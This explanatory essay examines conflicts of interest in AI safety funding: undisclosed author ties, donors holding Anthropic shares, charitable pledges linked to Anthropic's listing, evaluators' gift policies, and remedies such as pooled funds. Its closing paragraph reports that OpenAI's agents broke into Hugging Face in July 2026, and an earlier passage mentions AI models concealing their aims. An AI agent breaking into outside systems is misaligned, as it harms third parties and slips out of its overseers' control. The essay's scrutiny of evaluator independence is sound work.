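In 2024, seventeen researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, which argued that governments should require strong evidence of a risk before adopting far-reaching rules. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) pointed out that five of the seventeen had business affiliations that the article did not disclose. Joelle Pineau was vice president of AI research at Meta, and the other four had co-founded companies: Fei-Fei Li (World Labs), Percy Liang (Together AI), Gaël Varoquaux (the French company :probabl) and Ion Stoica (Databricks and Anyscale).

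By then the article carried a note, added by its authors in October 2024, that several of them had "unlisted affiliations" and that the article gave only their personal views. The note did not identify those authors or their companies, so a legislator still could not learn from it that a Meta executive was among the authors.

Casper and colleagues call the ties "conveniently hidden", which is a little unfair, since a web search would have found all five. The omission still matters because the article was about regulation and these companies had something to lose from it. Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm that later helped fund the campaign against strict AI laws, had invested in World Labs, Databricks and Anyscale. But the other twelve authors had no such affiliation on the list, and the article also called for registering models and reporting incidents, which companies don't generally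 ask for. The ties are a reason to check the article's argument. Casper and colleagues do so, replying that waiting for evidence makes sense for rules that restrict what companies build, but not for rules that require companies to produce it.

Their own acknowledgements thank nine people, including two of the seventeen authors, and name no funder.

### Donors with shares in Anthropic

Much of the money for research on existential risk comes from a few donors, and some of them own part of Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has funded such research for more than a decade, led the company's first investment round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, also invested. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, supply most of the money for Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker that was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Smith (2026) reports in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on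 Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that it has given away $7 billion, for global health and animal welfare as well as AI safety.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. He sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, as Fortune (2025) noted when he joined Anthropic. At Anthropic, he led the 2026 revision that dropped the pledge to pause from the company's safety framework, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. Karnofsky has publicly disclosed that he has a financial interest in both OpenAI and Anthropic through his wife.

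Critics disagree about whether these links make the donors' grantees too alarmist or the donors too timid. Bass (2026), who posts on X, alleged in September that Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, held more than $7.7 billion of Anthropic shares, most of its portfolio, and that the same shares had been worth $500 million about 16 months before. He concluded that the groups it funds depend on Anthropic's success, that they spread fear of AI to promote regulation, and that the evaluator METR is "on Anthropic's payroll". Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, accuses Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests".

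Bass's numbers are unconfirmed but plausible, since Anthropic's valuation rose about sixteenfold between March 2025 and its last private funding round. His claim about the payroll conflicts with METR's rules. METR told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or the people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. It also said it had turned down other donations to stay impartial. METR could still depend on Anthropic indirectly, through donors whose wealth rises and falls with the company's value.

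The evaluators' record gives some reason to doubt that this dependence controls what they say. METR criticised Anthropic's risk reporting, and Redwood Research, which received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025, questioned how much AI was really speeding up Anthropic's engineers. Both judgements were inconvenient for Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares. The donors' interest in AI risk also predates their shares, since Open Philanthropy was funding AI safety before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Tallinn signed the March 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, even though a pause would have held back a company he partly owned.

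None of this addresses Elmore's criticism, because a grant-maker can fund honest evaluators and still neglect groups that want Anthropic to stop. It may also reject those groups because it thinks their strategy is poor, and outsiders can't tell from a refusal alone which reason applied. In October 2025, Coefficient Giving conceded that it supplied a concentrated share of the field's philanthropic money and urged other donors to "correct our blind spots". Alexander Berger, its chief executive, told Smith that the organization was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation".

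### What the listing changed

The November listing made the links between Anthropic and charity much larger. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, describes three sources of money.

Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, 5 percent of the company, into a new Public Benefit Fund. About half of its staff have joined a share donation programme, in which Anthropic gives up to three shares for every one an employee pledges. The seven founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price. The prospectus calls the founders' promises "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

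TechCrunch estimated the first two sources at $156 billion when the shares traded at about $95, so each $1 change in the share price changes their value by about $1.6 billion. The value of the planned charity grew by roughly $80 billion between the shares' low in late November and their high on 3 December.

The board may add another 2 percent of the company to the fund for every 50 percent rise in its value, according to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). Canelakes estimates that the first such rise would be reached at about $124.50 a share, just over a dollar above that high.

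A founder who keeps a fifth of an enormous fortune still gains personally when the shares rise. But even a founder who gave everything away would have a conflict of interest, because a higher share price would give them more money for the causes they care about. This could bias a generous person as easily as a greedy one, and the generous person might feel less uneasy about it.

*Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that many Anthropic employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until next spring. The founders may have to wait up to a year from the offering. Charities that hope for a gift in 2027 have an incentive to avoid offending Anthropic's staff now, before any money has arrived for a researcher to trace.

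OpenAI has a similar arrangement on a larger scale. The OpenAI Foundation holds a large stake in the company and makes grants for what it calls AI resilience, so part of its budget for managing AI's dangers depends on OpenAI's value. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, concludes that independent scrutiny of frontier AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". That could become accurate within a few years, but it is too strong now, because no one has yet received the largest sums and governments pay for some scrutiny.

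### The rift with the safety movement

Anthropic's wealth does not seem to have bought the loyalty of people who worry about extinction, since several of them criticized the company just before it became rich enough to fund them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who co-founded a group that sets safety benchmarks, told Nolan that "many researchers I know" thought Anthropic was the company most likely "to get everyone killed". More than 100 people, including Jacob Coxon, protested outside its San Francisco headquarters on the day of the listing and demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement. Anthropic replied that it remained true to its aim of making companies compete on safety.

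The rift is evidence against Bass's description of a single network in which everyone needs Anthropic to succeed. It is weaker evidence about the groups most likely to receive Anthropic money, such as those that test models or study alignment. A director who toned down a report to protect a future donation would not have told a reporter about it.

### Rules and remedies

Organisations that study AI risk have very different rules on accepting company money. Transformer compared several of them in March 2026. It discloses its own interest, since its main funder is Coefficient Giving and its publisher is the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism.

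| Organisation | Rule on money from AI companies and their staff |
|---|---|
| METR | Refuses companies, executives and close working contacts |
| Tarbell Center | Refuses frontier companies and their employees |
| Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress | Accepts money from large AI companies |
| Center for AI Safety, FAR AI, MIRI | No published policy on gifts from frontier companies' staff |

Disclosure is the easiest remedy. Abdalla and Abdalla want every researcher to post a complete funding history online, which would also supply the funding information missing from 118 cases in their own study. The social media papers show that journals can't rely on authors to volunteer this information. Even with full disclosure, readers must decide how much to discount what they read, and participants in the coin-jar experiment discounted too little.

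Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires staff who investigate grants to list relatives, partners, close friends, past employers and financial interests, and to update the list at least once a year. The organization's lawyers can then bring in an independent reviewer or remove the staff member from the case. Staff may not trade shares on a restricted list. These rules are stricter than those most professors face, but the lists are internal. The published summary covers the interests of staff but not the shares of the foundation that supplies most of the money, and a main donor cannot be recused from decisions about the whole budget.

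Selling the shares would solve that problem. If Bass's figure is right, a halving of Anthropic's share price would cost Good Ventures almost $4 billion, about two years of Coefficient Giving's current spending. A sale would end that exposure and leave the money available for grants. Selling was difficult while Anthropic was private, but the listing created a market, and most holders' lock-ups end within 180 days. However, the foundation would miss any further rise in the share price. For Anthropic's founders, keeping control is a better reason to delay selling than charity is, since they would eventually lose their say over the company if they sold.

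Pooled funding puts a committee between the donor and the recipient. In 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists, including Tallinn, started a safety research fund of just over $10 million. Pooling makes it harder for one company to punish a critic. It doesn't help if the whole fund shrinks when AI stocks fall, or if all its contributors overlook the same problems. Abdalla and Abdalla suggest sending company money through national research agencies, which already fund scientists whom no company would choose.

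The best evidence on any of these remedies comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where polluters used to hire and pay their own environmental auditors. In a 2013 study of 473 factories, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan randomly assigned some to a new system. Auditors in that system received a fixed fee from a central pool, could not choose their clients, and knew that someone might repeat their measurements. They became about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. Because the new system changed several things at once, the experiment can't show how much the source of the fee mattered by itself. Factory smoke is also much easier to measure than whether an AI model conceals its aims.

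METR refuses company money and Britain's AI Security Institute is publicly funded, so each achieves part of that design. Anthropic's framework also requires that outside reviewers have no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky has acknowledged that this is difficult because Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for the nonprofits best placed to do the reviewing. Even under a rule against gifts from executives, thousands of other employees could together become an evaluator's largest source of income, with Anthropic matching the shares they donate.

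Even if a neutral fund paid evaluators, the companies would still decide who gets to see their models. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and OpenAI chose which outsiders would analyse the breach. One of the two main groups was Redwood, whose largest known grant came from a funder with close ties to OpenAI's chief rival.
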